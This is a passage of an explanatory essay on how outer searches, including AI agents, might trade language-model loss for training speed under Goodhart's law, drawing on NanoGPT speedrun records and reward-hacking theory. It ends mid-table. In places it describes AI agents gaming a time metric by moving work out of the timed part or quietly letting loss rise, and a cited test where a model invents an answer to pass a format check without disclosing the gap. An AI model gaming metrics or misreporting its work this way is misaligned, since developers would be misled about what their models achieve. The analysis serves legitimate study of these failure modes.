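# Trading loss for speed in language-model training, and when it becomes a case of Goodhart's law

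## What is traded when a training run is made faster?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Developers train one by showing it a large amount of text and repeatedly adjusting it to give a higher probability to what actually comes next. This takes a lot of expensive computing time, so developers put much effort into changing the training code to make training faster. Some changes produce the same model in less time, but others also make the model slightly worse at predicting text. Whether a developer should accept a change of the second kind depends on how much worse the model gets and on what else the developer could do with the saved time.

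Trading loss for speed needs more care when an automated search looks for the changes and scores them only on time. Such a search may keep any change that saves time, however much it raises the loss. This would be a case of Goodhart's law, in which pursuing a measure defeats the purpose it stood for. Much of the public evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality on fixed hardware in the shortest time.

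Quality here means loss. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary some probability of coming next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next:

L = −(1/n) · Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where n is the number of tokens and xᵢ is the i-th of them. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and lower is better. The speedrun asks for a loss of 3.28 nats. At that level the model's typical probability for the right token (the geometric mean) is e^−3.28, or about 3.8 per cent. A rise of 0.01 nats lowers this typical probability by about one hundredth of its value, wherever the loss started.

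A model can reach a low loss on its training text partly by memorising it. Developers therefore compute the loss on text they have kept out of training. This validation loss is a better guide to how the model will do on text it has not seen.

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers. The model that the speedrun started from has 124 million of them. Training adjusts the weights in steps. In each step, the computer takes a batch of text, computes the model's loss on it, works out whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce that loss, and changes each weight slightly. Recent speedrun entries take somewhat under 1,500 steps. A run's wall-clock time is the elapsed time it takes on stated hardware.

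### Steps and seconds per step

The wall-clock time T of a run is the number of steps N times the average number of seconds per step, s:

T = N × s

If each batch holds B tokens, the run processes N × B tokens in total, at a throughput of B/s tokens per second. The number of tokens a run needs to reach a given loss depends on its sample efficiency, which is how much the loss falls per token. A run can therefore reach a fixed loss sooner by processing tokens faster or by needing fewer of them.

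Pure throughput gains are the easy case because they speed up training without making the loss worse. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) lists an upgrade of PyTorch, the software library beneath the training code, as the only change behind a speedrun record that fell from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes. The arithmetic of training stayed essentially the same but ran faster.

Muon, an algorithm for updating the weights that first appeared in a speedrun record in October 2024, mostly reduces the number of steps. Jordan estimates that it is about 1.5 times as sample-efficient as the usual method and adds under 2 per cent to the wall-clock time of each step. A run with 1/1.5 as many steps, each taking 1.02 times as long, finishes in about 0.68 times the original time. The overhead was evidently more than 2 per cent in the earliest Muon runs. Two weeks after Muon's first record, Jordan spread its extra computation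 over the eight GPUs (the processors that do the training), and the record fell from 15.2 to 13.1 minutes.

Muon thus moves the two factors in opposite directions, and a record from May 2026 does the same on a smaller scale. It added a learnable correction to the model's attention layers, the parts that let a model draw on earlier tokens. On the test machine, the correction slowed each step by about 1.4 per cent, from 54.3 to 55.1 milliseconds. It also lowered the loss enough that the run could drop 30 of its 1,480 steps, or 2 per cent, and still finish with a loss under 3.28. Overall, the change saved 0.55 seconds in a run of about 80 seconds.

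The same team also tried halving the width of the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. This made the run about 13 seconds faster but left the loss 0.04 nats above the limit, so they rejected it. A smaller cut of this kind can be kept if another change to the code has lowered the loss enough to offset it. The record list reproduced in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) includes an entry that saved 0.9 seconds and is described only as "Drop first MLP layer" (an MLP is a feed-forward layer). Removing a layer reduces the model's capacity, which on its own would normally be expected to raise the loss.

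The speedrun got faster mainly by training on fewer tokens. By early 2025, according to Jordan's figures, the time had fallen from 45 minutes to 3, a factor of 15, while the number of training tokens had fallen from 10 billion to 0.73 billion, a factor of almost 14. Throughput had therefore risen by only about a tenth. The PyTorch upgrade alone provided most of that gain, and there were other engineering gains too, so some of the changes that improved sample efficiency probably slowed the processing of tokens.

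*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* sorts the changes behind a stretch of records later in 2025 into machine learning and engineering, and roughly estimates the seconds each one saved. The machine-learning changes add up to about 19 seconds and the engineering changes to about 9. Not all of the 19 seconds came from better sample efficiency, because the machine-learning changes include the dropped MLP layer, which saved 1.5 seconds, and wider use of bfloat16, a number format that computes faster because it rounds more coarsely, which saved half a second. Both changes shorten each step and could plausibly raise the loss.

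### Two things called an optimiser

The word "optimiser" has two uses in this subject, and confusing them makes the argument about Goodhart's law hard to follow.

The training optimiser is the algorithm that updates the weights at each step within a single run. Examples are AdamW, long the standard choice, and Muon. The optimiser calculates each update to lower the loss on the current batch, without taking time into account.

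The outer search is whoever or whatever changes the training code between runs: a person, a program, an AI agent, or a whole community of contestants. It works in a loop:

1. Propose a change to the code.
2. Run the training with the change in place.
3. Measure the result, usually the time and the validation loss.
4. Keep the change if the result passes some test, and otherwise revert to the previous code.

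The test in the last step is the acceptance rule. The simplest rule judges a change by a single number. Human teams are usually more careful. The team that set the May 2026 record tested each idea in its own copy of the code with a single run, which ruled out about a third of them. It then gave most of the rest eight runs, because the loss varies slightly between runs of the same code. The team tried about two dozen approaches this way, and most made things worse.

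The worry about trading loss for speed concerns the outer search. The training optimiser lowers the loss as far as it can within the setup it is given. If a faster run ends with a higher loss, the outer search probably chose fewer steps, a smaller model or coarser arithmetic, and the acceptance rule allowed the change.

AI systems now carry out a growing share of this loop, including at the companies that build the most capable models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an independent evaluation group, estimated that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*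 (2026), and guessed that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration is due to AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Shortening a training run is about as well specified as research tasks get, so it is a natural job to give an agent. Loss now also has uses beyond the training team. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which uses raw text. He was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories use loss, along with other measurements, to limit how far they advance before they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but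 sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. If an agent's changes worsen loss in exchange for speed, they affect a number that people now use for forecasts and may come to use for policy.

### Three kinds of goal

What the outer search keeps depends on the goal it works under. Public contests and experiments use three.

The speedrun ranks training runs by time and counts only those that end at or below a fixed loss. Reducing the loss further doesn't improve a run's ranking.

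The reverse is to fix the training time and minimize the loss. One public contest has a track capped at two hours on a single machine with eight H100 GPUs, where the record goes to the entry with the lowest validation loss.

A third goal is to reach a fixed loss in the fewest steps. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI agents working on a version of the speedrun with this goal. They could change only the training optimiser, the schedules, the initialisation and some other settings. (Here "optimiser" can mean either the agents' outer search or the training optimiser it changes.) The agents reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990.

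Suppose, for example, that change A makes every step 4 per cent quicker but means that the run needs 2 per cent more steps to reach the same loss. The run then takes 0.96 × 1.02 ≈ 0.98 times as long. A search for the least time would keep A. So would a search for the lowest loss in a fixed time, because about 4 per cent more steps now fit into that time and only 2 per cent more are needed to break even. A search for the fewest steps would reject it. If change B instead makes every step 4 per cent slower and saves 2 per cent of the steps, the run takes about 2 per cent longer, and only the search for the fewest steps would keep B.

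Counting steps therefore gives an agent no reason to make each step faster if that makes the model worse. But it also means there is no penalty for making each step slower. This is presumably a reason to restrict what the agents may change. A search that could freely enlarge the model or the batch would reduce the number of training steps without finding anything of interest.

The two goals that involve the clock lead to the same conclusion about A and B, but every improvement ends up as lower loss under a fixed time limit and as less time under a fixed loss limit. With a loss limit of 3.28, a contestant whose run finishes comfortably below it has a reason to shorten the run until the loss is only just below the limit.

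### The NanoGPT speedrun

The contest grew out of work by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher known for writing minimal language-model training programs for teaching, including NanoGPT and the later llm.c. In May 2024 Karpathy used llm.c to reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. This took 45 minutes on eight H100s, a type of Nvidia GPU common in data centres. Keller Jordan, who maintains the speedrun, took the result as the first record and set the loss limit to match it. Entrants must use eight H100s to bring a network's validation loss down to 3.28 or lower on FineWeb, a large public collection of text from the web. There is also a track for a larger model, with a limit of 2.92, but most of the activity and nearly all of the discussion concern the small one.

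Under the rules in February 2025, entrants could not alter the stream of training or validation text, though they could change how the code groups it into batches and sequences. The mean validation loss over repeated runs had to be at or below 3.28, with enough runs to establish this at p < 0.01. Entrants also could not use certain extra compiler settings, which save a few seconds of training but require a very long preparation that is not timed. The rules otherwise allowed "anything and everything".

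A run from January 2025 shows why the first rule is needed. A contestant finished in 2.77 minutes, faster than the record at the time, by replacing the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens. The new tokeniser's vocabulary was almost half the size, which saved a lot of computation in the model's first and last layers. Jordan listed the run as notable but outside the rules. Loss is an average per token, so two losses are directly comparable only if the tokens are the same.

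Within these rules the time has fallen a very long way.

| Date | Record time | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | Karpathy's llm.c baseline |
| June 2024 | 31.4 min | Better learning rate; a newer way of encoding token positions |
| October 2024 | 24.9 min | The Muon training optimiser |
| November 2024 | 5.03 min | A new attention library and much longer sequences (previous record 7.2 min) |
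| January 2025 | 2.99 min | Several changes to attention and to the training optimisers |
| March 2026 | 1.43 min | The 77th record |
| May 2026 | 81.2 s | The learnable attention correction described above |
| By October 2026 | 39.9 s | Many changes at once, among them a shallower model and lower-precision arithmetic |
| October 2026 | 6.7 s | Hints from a lookup table |

The 77 records up to March 2026 came from 36 contributors and made training about 31 times faster. Most of the speed-up came from shallow or moderately deep ideas (new library versions, retuned settings, and known techniques that needed some adapting), which together made training roughly 21 times faster. Deeper ideas contributed a further factor of about 1.5. Techniques that contestants imported directly from papers or libraries account for a factor of 6.7, ones that they adapted substantially for 3.0, and ones that they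 invented for 1.6. One reader sorted the records by judgement, with an AI assistant's help, so the exact figures for each category are not very reliable. The shift towards inventions over time is clearer. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, whereas about a third of the later records were inventions. Four of the 77 records are credited to an AI agent alongside a human.

Some of this work has been used outside the contest. For example, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, were trained with Muon. The speedrun is therefore real, if small-scale, research on language-model training, which makes it useful as evidence. However, the record list gives only a time and a description for every entry. It does not give the effect of each change on loss, and it omits the many ideas that failed. If an entry says that a contestant dropped a layer and saved a second, readers can't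 tell whether the layer was useless, or whether it helped but an earlier improvement had lowered the loss enough to do without it. To tell these apart, they would need the logs of the runs, and preferably a run with only that change undone.

The latest record raises a different difficulty, because part of the model's prediction now comes from looking text up. Until October 2026 the machine's CPUs sat mostly idle while the GPUs trained. Brunborg put them to work on a table of which tokens tend to follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of training data. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. Brunborg reports that this cut the time from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds, a larger proportional cut than all the earlier records since January 2025 combined. The validation text happens to include passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of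 Venice* that occur one to five times in the table's source text. On passages like these, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, while the record run has a loss of 0.03 to 0.19. Brunborg adds that most of the gain comes from more ordinary material, such as stock phrases and birthday wishes. Karpathy's model reached the same loss through its weights alone, so the two models may well differ in what else they can do.

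## What does Goodhart's law predict for a search rewarded for speed?

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, stated his law in a discussion of monetary policy at a conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had begun to control inflation through the money supply, which they could measure in several ways, and each bank tended to choose the measure that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen, according to *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog. Goodhart commented that a regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) still quotes the law in these words, although the blog account describes it as a "humorous,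 throwaway line" based on only limited observation.

The best-known version of the law comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." From here on, "target" instead means what someone actually wants, and "proxy" means the measured quantity they pursue in its place.

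Suppose a developer's target is to have a good model soon, and the proxy is the wall-clock time of the training run. As long as people choose the changes and watch the loss, a shorter run is usually a real improvement. An outer search that scores only time puts pressure on this regularity, because some changes shorten the run but make the model worse. Under Goodhart's law, the regularity may then fail, but the law doesn't predict how badly, or whether the developer ends up worse off than before or merely less well off than the times suggest. Predicting that requires a model of how the proxy relates to the target, and several researchers have since developed such models.

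### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimising a proxy can destroy its relationship to the target. Several often occur together.

The regressional variant comes from error in the proxy. An option with an unusually high score probably has both a high true value and an error in its favor, so its true value is on average lower than the score suggests. If a search times each of fifty changes once and keeps the fastest, part of the winner's lead is probably luck. This happens with any measure that isn't exact.

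In the extremal variant, the proxy tracks the target over the range that people have observed but not beyond it. Making a model's feed-forward layers slightly narrower may save time and barely affect the loss, but the same may not hold for larger cuts. When the team behind the May 2026 speedrun record halved the width, the loss was 0.04 nats over the limit. Sometimes the underlying process changes at a certain point. Coarser rounding, for instance, may do little damage until small updates to the weights round to zero and those weights stop changing.

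The causal variant occurs when someone improves the proxy without affecting the target. For example, a developer who times only the training loop might move some data preparation ahead of it. The measured time falls, but the developer waits just as long for the model.

The adversarial variant involves another party with its own goal. A speedrun contestant wants a record, whereas the organisers presumably want better training methods, so a contestant might deliberately move work out of the timed part. The speedrun bans compiler settings that need very long untimed preparation, which blocks one way of doing this. An AI agent rewarded for speed has the same incentive as the contestant.

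This list expands an earlier one by Garrabrant, and not everyone accepts it. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about, and that any definition wide enough to include it is very broad. The objection has some force, because almost every measurement contains error. If regressional effects count, nearly every search is a case of Goodhart's law and the label is of little use to a developer. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the regressional variant as the easiest to beat ("just use Bayes!") and the extremal one as harder to anticipate, because the system's behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger. For training speed, it is more useful to ask whether pursuing the proxy makes the target worse.

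### When the proxy is the target plus noise

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Write G for the target, ξ for the noise and M = G + ξ for the proxy. Assume that G and ξ are independent and Gaussian with mean zero, and call their variances a and b. The expected target, given a proxy score of m, is then

E[G | M = m] = a / (a + b) · m

which is the score times the target's share of the variance.

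To derive this, choose k so that the remainder G − kM has zero covariance with M. That covariance is a − k(a + b), so k = a/(a + b). Because G and M are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance makes the remainder independent of M. The remainder has mean zero, and its mean is still zero given the score M = m. Since G is kM plus the remainder, its expected value given that score is km.

Suppose a search proposes changes to an 80-second run. Let M be the number of seconds a change saves, and let G be the number it would still save if the developer then adjusted the length of the run to bring the loss back to its old value. The noise ξ = M − G is the saving that came from letting the loss rise, and it is negative for a change that lowers the loss. If G has a standard deviation of 1 second across all proposals and ξ has one of 0.5 seconds, the target G accounts for 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 of the variance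 in M. When a change saves 3 seconds, the developer should then expect 2.4 of them to be a real gain and 0.6 to have come from a worse model. After ten such changes, if their effects add up, the run is 30 seconds shorter and about 6 of those seconds came from higher loss.

Choosing the change with the highest score is still right, since the expected target rises in proportion to the score. The developer does better by accepting these changes than by rejecting them, but the reported gain is too large, and the loss rises without anyone having decided that it should.

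Independence is a doubtful assumption here, though. Cutting a large part out of the model saves many seconds and may do more harm than those seconds are worth, in which case ξ is large exactly when G is negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow for this. If c is the covariance between G and ξ, the expected target among options scoring above a high threshold m is approximately

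(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) · m

and the derivation above gives the same multiplier for an option that scores exactly m. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the target varies more than the noise (a > b), which guarantees that the multiplier is positive. The target then keeps rising with the proxy, even though the correlation between them among the top scorers shrinks towards zero. They call this situation benign.

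If the noise varies more than the target, the multiplier can be negative. For example, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.5/2 = −0.25, so a change that saves 3 seconds has an expected true value of −0.75 seconds. This would describe a search whose proposals differ mainly in how much of the model they cut, and whose largest cuts do more harm to the loss than the saved time makes up for. The time score is therefore a fairly good guide when most proposals are changes such as faster library versions, but may be a very bad one when most are cuts. Nobody can estimate these variances from the speedrun's record list, because it leaves out the changes' effects on loss.

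The effect of selection also depends on the shape of the noise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, assume that the noise is independent of the target. If both are Gaussian and the noise has a tenth of the target's standard deviation, the proxy remains useful until the search keeps only about one option in 5 × 10²¹, which no real search will do. But if the noise follows a power law, so that very large errors are rare but not negligible, and has a thicker tail than the target, the proxy and the target can be negatively correlated among the top scorers. Selecting harder then gives worse results on the target. For such cases, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough rule that it can be counterproductive to keep less than about the top 14 per cent when the correlation between proxy and target over all the options is 0.99, or less than about the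 top half when it is 0.9.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed example in which the error depends on the target, with the largest errors occurring where the target is smallest. As the search pushes the proxy up, the expected target falls to its minimum. Training time has no heavy tail in the strict sense, because a change cannot save more seconds than the run takes. But it resembles this example in that the change that saves the most time, deleting the training altogether, also leaves the worst model.

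### When the proxy leaves something out

In the noise models, the proxy contains the target. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, instead consider a proxy that omits part of what someone values. A search that scores time and ignores loss uses a proxy of this kind. Their model makes the following assumptions:

1. The world has several attributes, and a person's utility increases with each of them.
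2. A constraint limits which combinations of attributes are possible. Raising any attribute uses up some of the room that the constraint leaves, as if all of them drew on one budget.
3. Each attribute has a minimum.
4. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of those.
5. The optimiser continues until the proxy is as high as the constraint allows.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed budget to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This would increase the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

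Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome is unsurprising and need not be bad, since an attribute's minimum might be tolerable. Their second theorem gives the conditions for real harm. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and the minimum of some omitted attribute must be low enough. The person's utility can then fall below any given level. Diminishing returns are a typical reason for the first condition to hold, because each further gain in the proxy adds less utility while each further sacrifice removes more. In their example, a website's recommendation system affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Whichever two of these the proxy includes, utility eventually falls below its starting value, though it rises at first when the proxy is revenue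 and engagement.

Suppose a search scores only time, and the attributes are speed and model quality, with lower loss meaning higher quality. The theorem then predicts that the search ends with quality, the omitted attribute, at its minimum, which means a run with no training steps. An untrained model gives roughly equal probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, so its loss would be about ln 50,257 ≈ 10.8 nats, compared with the speedrun's limit of 3.28.

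Training clearly meets some of the assumptions. Developers want both speed and quality, a score based on time alone omits quality, and the lowest possible quality is bad enough, since an untrained model is useless.

It is less clear that speed and quality draw on a shared budget. For a fixed method, more steps lower the loss but take longer, so speed and quality compete. But an outer search also looks for better methods, which can improve both. By May 2026 the speedrun record had fallen from 45 minutes to about 81 seconds with the loss limit unchanged, so the early code evidently left a lot of room for such improvements. The theorem describes only where a search ends. Along the way, a search on inefficient code would probably find many speedups that don't raise the loss, and rely more on ones that do as the others become scarce. This order is a guess, but one could test it by undoing changes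 from different stages of a long search and measuring the effect on loss.

How much loss a search gives up for speed depends on who or what is searching. People stop early and don't seriously propose a run with no training steps. An automated search that scores runs only on time and can edit the number of steps could propose one with its first change, but the result would be so obviously useless that someone would notice. A search that stops part of the way causes more trouble in practice, because a loss that is 0.01 or 0.02 nats too high doesn't look like a failure.

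A loss limit changes the prediction by raising the minimum to which the model's quality can fall. If a run must end at a loss of 3.28 or lower to count, the theorem implies that a thorough search will use up any loss margin (the distance between a run's mean loss and the limit). This does no great harm if the developer is content with a loss of 3.28. However, the limit protects only the loss. Anything else that the developer values and that competes with speed is still an omitted attribute, which might include the model's ability on text unlike the validation set, or how well the code works at other model sizes. The October 2026 record, with its lookup table, could be a case of this.

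### Is time a hackable proxy for loss?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offer a stricter test that requires no assumptions about budgets or noise. Their setting is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward that one should expect from following it. Given two reward functions, with totals J₁ and J₂, and a set of policies, they call the pair hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

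J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A pair of rewards is hackable if the rewards ever rank two policies in opposite orders. Otherwise, raising one reward cannot lower the other, and the pair is unhackable.

The definition applies to training if each version of the training code counts as a policy, J₁ is the negative of the final loss, and J₂ is the negative of the time. Halving the feed-forward layers in the speedrun code from May 2026 made it about 13 seconds faster but raised the loss. The original and halved versions are therefore a pair that meets the definition, so time and loss are hackable. Almost any training code provides such a pair, since running it for fewer steps normally takes less time and gives a higher loss.

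A developer who wants both speed and quality may have as a target a weighted sum of time and loss, rather than loss alone. Some reversals between time and loss then no longer matter, because the time saved is worth the extra loss. But time is still hackable with respect to this target as long as loss has enough weight for the developer to prefer the existing model to an untrained one.

Time and loss are still hackable after adding a loss limit. A run that reaches a loss of 3.279 in 79 seconds ranks above one that reaches 3.270 in 80 seconds, provided both meet the limit.

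Skalse and colleagues show that their condition is hard to meet. If the set contains all policies, including ones that choose actions at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one of them is the same for every policy. But for any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, some less trivial unhackable proxy always exists. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms. A proxy that rewards it for cleaning two of the rooms is unhackable, but one that rewards it for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms.

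The outcome therefore depends heavily on what the search is allowed to change. If it can only replace parts of the code with faster implementations of the same arithmetic, every version gives the same loss, apart from small rounding differences. There are then no meaningful reversals, and the search can safely minimize time. If it can also change the number of steps or the size of the model, reversals are easy to find.

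The definition has an important weakness, which Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It depends only on whether a bad pair of policies exists, not on how likely a search is to move from the better one to the worse. In their words, "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They suggest counting a reversal only if the true reward differs by more than some small amount. That would suit training well, since a rise of 0.0001 nats in loss hardly matters.

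Laidlaw and colleagues define the term differently in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving in a traffic simulation, and require the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states this definition formally and describes it as less strict than Skalse and colleagues'.

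For training, the natural base policy is the developer's existing code. If the score is time alone, the best-scoring run leaves the model untrained, which is worse than what the developer started with. Time alone is therefore hackable on this definition too, assuming it was a reasonable proxy across ordinary changes to the code. Adding a loss limit can change that result. A run that reaches 3.28 in half the time is better than the old one for a developer who cares about time and is content with that loss, even if the search used up some loss margin. It would be worse only if the search had damaged something that neither time nor loss measures. This definition seems closer to what most people mean by a harmful proxy. The definition by Skalse and colleagues is more useful for a developer who wants to know whether a search could ever improve the score by giving up something the score doesn't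 count.

### Specification gaming, overfitting and open compromise

Specification gaming is one of three other things that can look like Goodhart's law in this setting. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as specification gaming if it scores highly but the model's developers or users did not intend it. In one of the paper's tests, a model has to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The model games the specification if it invents an answer that passes a loose format check and doesn't mention that the description is missing.

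Specification gaming is a behavior of an agent, while a Goodhart effect is a change in the relationship between a proxy and a target. The two overlap when an agent stops the clock early, which Manheim and Garrabrant would class as adversarial. But a search that keeps the luckiest of fifty timings produces a regressional effect even if no agent games anything. Trading loss for speed may or may not be specification gaming, depending on the instructions. If they say that any loss under 3.28 is acceptable, an agent that removes training steps until the loss is 3.279 has done what its developers asked. If the developers asked only for faster training and assumed the model would stay as good, the same edit is specification gaming, because it satisfies the instructions as written but not what the developers intended.

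Overfitting means fitting the training data so closely that the model does worse on other data. El-Mhamdi and Hoang regard it as an instance of Goodhart's law, with the loss on the training sample as the proxy and the loss on unseen data as the target. That makes it a relative of the problem with speed, but the two are easy to tell apart. An overfitted model has a low loss on its training text and a higher one on new text. A model that a search has weakened to save time will usually have a higher loss on both, so the ordinary validation loss is enough to reveal the damage. The developer only has to look at it. (An outer search can also overfit to the validation text, by testing a great many changes on the same passages and keeping those that happen to suit them. Detecting this takes fresh text.)

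A developer may accept a change knowing that it saves 2 per cent of the time and adds 0.002 nats to the loss. This is an open compromise, and no proxy has failed, because the target includes both quantities and the developer has weighed them against each other. A search that measures only time might make the same edit and produce an identical model. Whether the trade is good depends on what else the saved time could be used for. Goodhart's law applies to the rule for accepting changes. A rule based only on time will accept this change, but it will also accept one that saves the same 2 per cent and adds 0.2 nats.

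A contestant who drops a layer and still finishes under 3.28 is making a compromise that the speedrun's rules openly allow. Whether Goodhart's law applies depends on the wider purpose you judge the speedrun by. If that purpose is to find methods that make training more efficient in general, some records may serve it much less well than you would expect from their times.

### When pursuing a proxy does no harm

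Some of the results above describe safe conditions. A higher score means a higher expected target when the noise is Gaussian and varies less than the target, and no reversal is possible when the set of changes is suitably restricted.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility if the optimiser has to keep every omitted attribute at its initial value and the proxy values the rest as the person does. For a search that scores time, this means accepting a change only if the loss, and whatever else the developer cares about, stays the same. It is hard to know everything that has to be held fixed.

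Their other condition allows the omitted attributes to fall. If the proxy contains the attributes that currently give the person the most utility per unit of the shared budget, and the optimiser puts everything it takes from the omitted attributes into the proxy, then small increases in the proxy also increase utility. A developer with a very good model and a very slow run may be in this position, since giving up a little quality saves a lot of valuable time. The guarantee holds only near the starting point. As the loss rises and the run gets shorter, further speed becomes worth less and quality worth more, until the developer needs a different proxy. A search left running overnight with a fixed score can't detect when that happens. It may also waste quality, for example by accepting a change that saves a tenth of a second but raises the loss a great deal.

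Hennessy and Goodhart show that a measure can stay useful despite manipulation if the person using it knows what manipulation costs. In their model, a statistician fits a prediction formula to honest past data and publishes it. The people it scores, such as credit applicants, then alter their own data to get a better prediction, at a cost the statistician knows. In the simplest version, the cost depends only on the size of the alteration, so everyone shifts their data by the same amount and every prediction rises equally. The statistician can calculate this rise in advance and subtract it from the formula's constant term. The predictions are then as good as they would be with honest data, although people still put effort into alterations that gain them nothing.

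A developer could make a similar correction for speed by estimating how many seconds a run saves for each thousandth of a nat of added loss, and subtracting those seconds from the score. The correction depends on the accuracy of that estimate. Hennessy and Goodhart mention work by Frankel and Kartik in which people differ from one another and no correction removes all of the bias. If the seconds saved per thousandth of a nat likewise differ between versions of the training code, a single estimate will subtract too much for some changes and too little for others, and the search will tend to find those with too little subtracted.

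## When is a faster run with a higher loss a good trade?

Correcting a time score for added loss requires estimating how many seconds that loss is worth. A developer can get this estimate from the training code itself, because training for longer usually lowers the loss.

### The price of loss in seconds

Suppose a change to the code saves s seconds and raises the final loss by d nats. The developer can keep the change and then lengthen the run until the loss is back where it was. If one more second of training near the end of the run removes r nats, this takes about d/r seconds. The change is worth keeping if the repair takes less time than the change saved:

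d / r < s

The quantity r is the exchange rate between loss and time. The same test can be written as d < r × s, which compares the change with a shorter run of the old code. Shortening the old run by s seconds would raise its loss by about r × s, so if a change adds more loss than that, training the old code for fewer steps is a better way to save the time.

The test doesn't depend on how much the developer values a second. A developer with less time will choose a shorter run, but any developer does better with code that passes the test than with code that fails it, at least for run lengths close to the one where r was measured.

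The exchange rate is the slope of a loss curve, with the sign reversed, but it has to be the right curve. Developers usually reduce the learning rate (the size of each update) towards the end of a run, and the loss falls unusually fast while they do. The slope over the last seconds of a single run would therefore exaggerate what a longer run could achieve. The relevant curve joins the final losses of complete runs of different lengths, each with a schedule that fits its length. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, fitted curves of this kind:

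L(D) = E + k · D^(−β)

where D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that more data can't remove at that model size, and k and β are constants. They then solved the equation for D to find how many tokens a run would need to reach a chosen loss. A developer who wants to know the cost of undoing a rise in loss can do the same calculation.

If the code processes tokens at a steady speed, D is proportional to the time T, and differentiating gives

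r = β · (L − E) / T

The exchange rate r falls as training gets longer, because L − E shrinks and T grows. Bergsma and colleagues estimated β at about 0.28 for their models. With that value, doubling the length of a run cuts r to about 41 per cent of what it was, and cuts the loss removed by an extra 1 per cent of run time to about 82 per cent. A given amount of added loss therefore takes more seconds to undo in a longer run, and a larger share of the run.

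The exchange rate also gives the price of a loss limit. The speedrun asks contestants to choose code x and a run time T that make T as small as possible, provided the loss ℓ(x, T) is at most 3.28. The standard method for such problems is to add the constraint to the objective, multiplied by a price μ:

T + μ · (ℓ(x, T) − 3.28)

At the best run time, the derivative of this expression with respect to T is zero, so 1 + μ · ∂ℓ/∂T = 0. Since ∂ℓ/∂T is −r, μ equals 1/r. For small changes, μ is the number of seconds the best run would save per nat if the organisers relaxed the limit. A modification that saves s seconds and adds d nats lowers the expression exactly when d/r < s, which is the original test. This value of μ applies only once a run has used up its loss margin.

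### The exchange rate in the May 2026 record

The team that set the May 2026 speedrun record took the measurements needed to calculate the exchange rate. On a machine with eight H200 GPUs, they ran three versions of the code ten times each: the existing code, the existing code with only 30 steps removed, and the existing code with 30 steps removed and their correction to the attention layers added.

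| Version | Steps | Time (s) | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing code | 1,480 | 80.400 ± 0.105 | 3.27941 ± 0.00145 |
| 30 steps removed | 1,450 | 78.760 ± 0.046 | 3.28316 ± 0.00093 |
| 30 steps removed, attention correction added | 1,450 | 79.846 ± 0.206 | 3.27865 ± 0.00105 |

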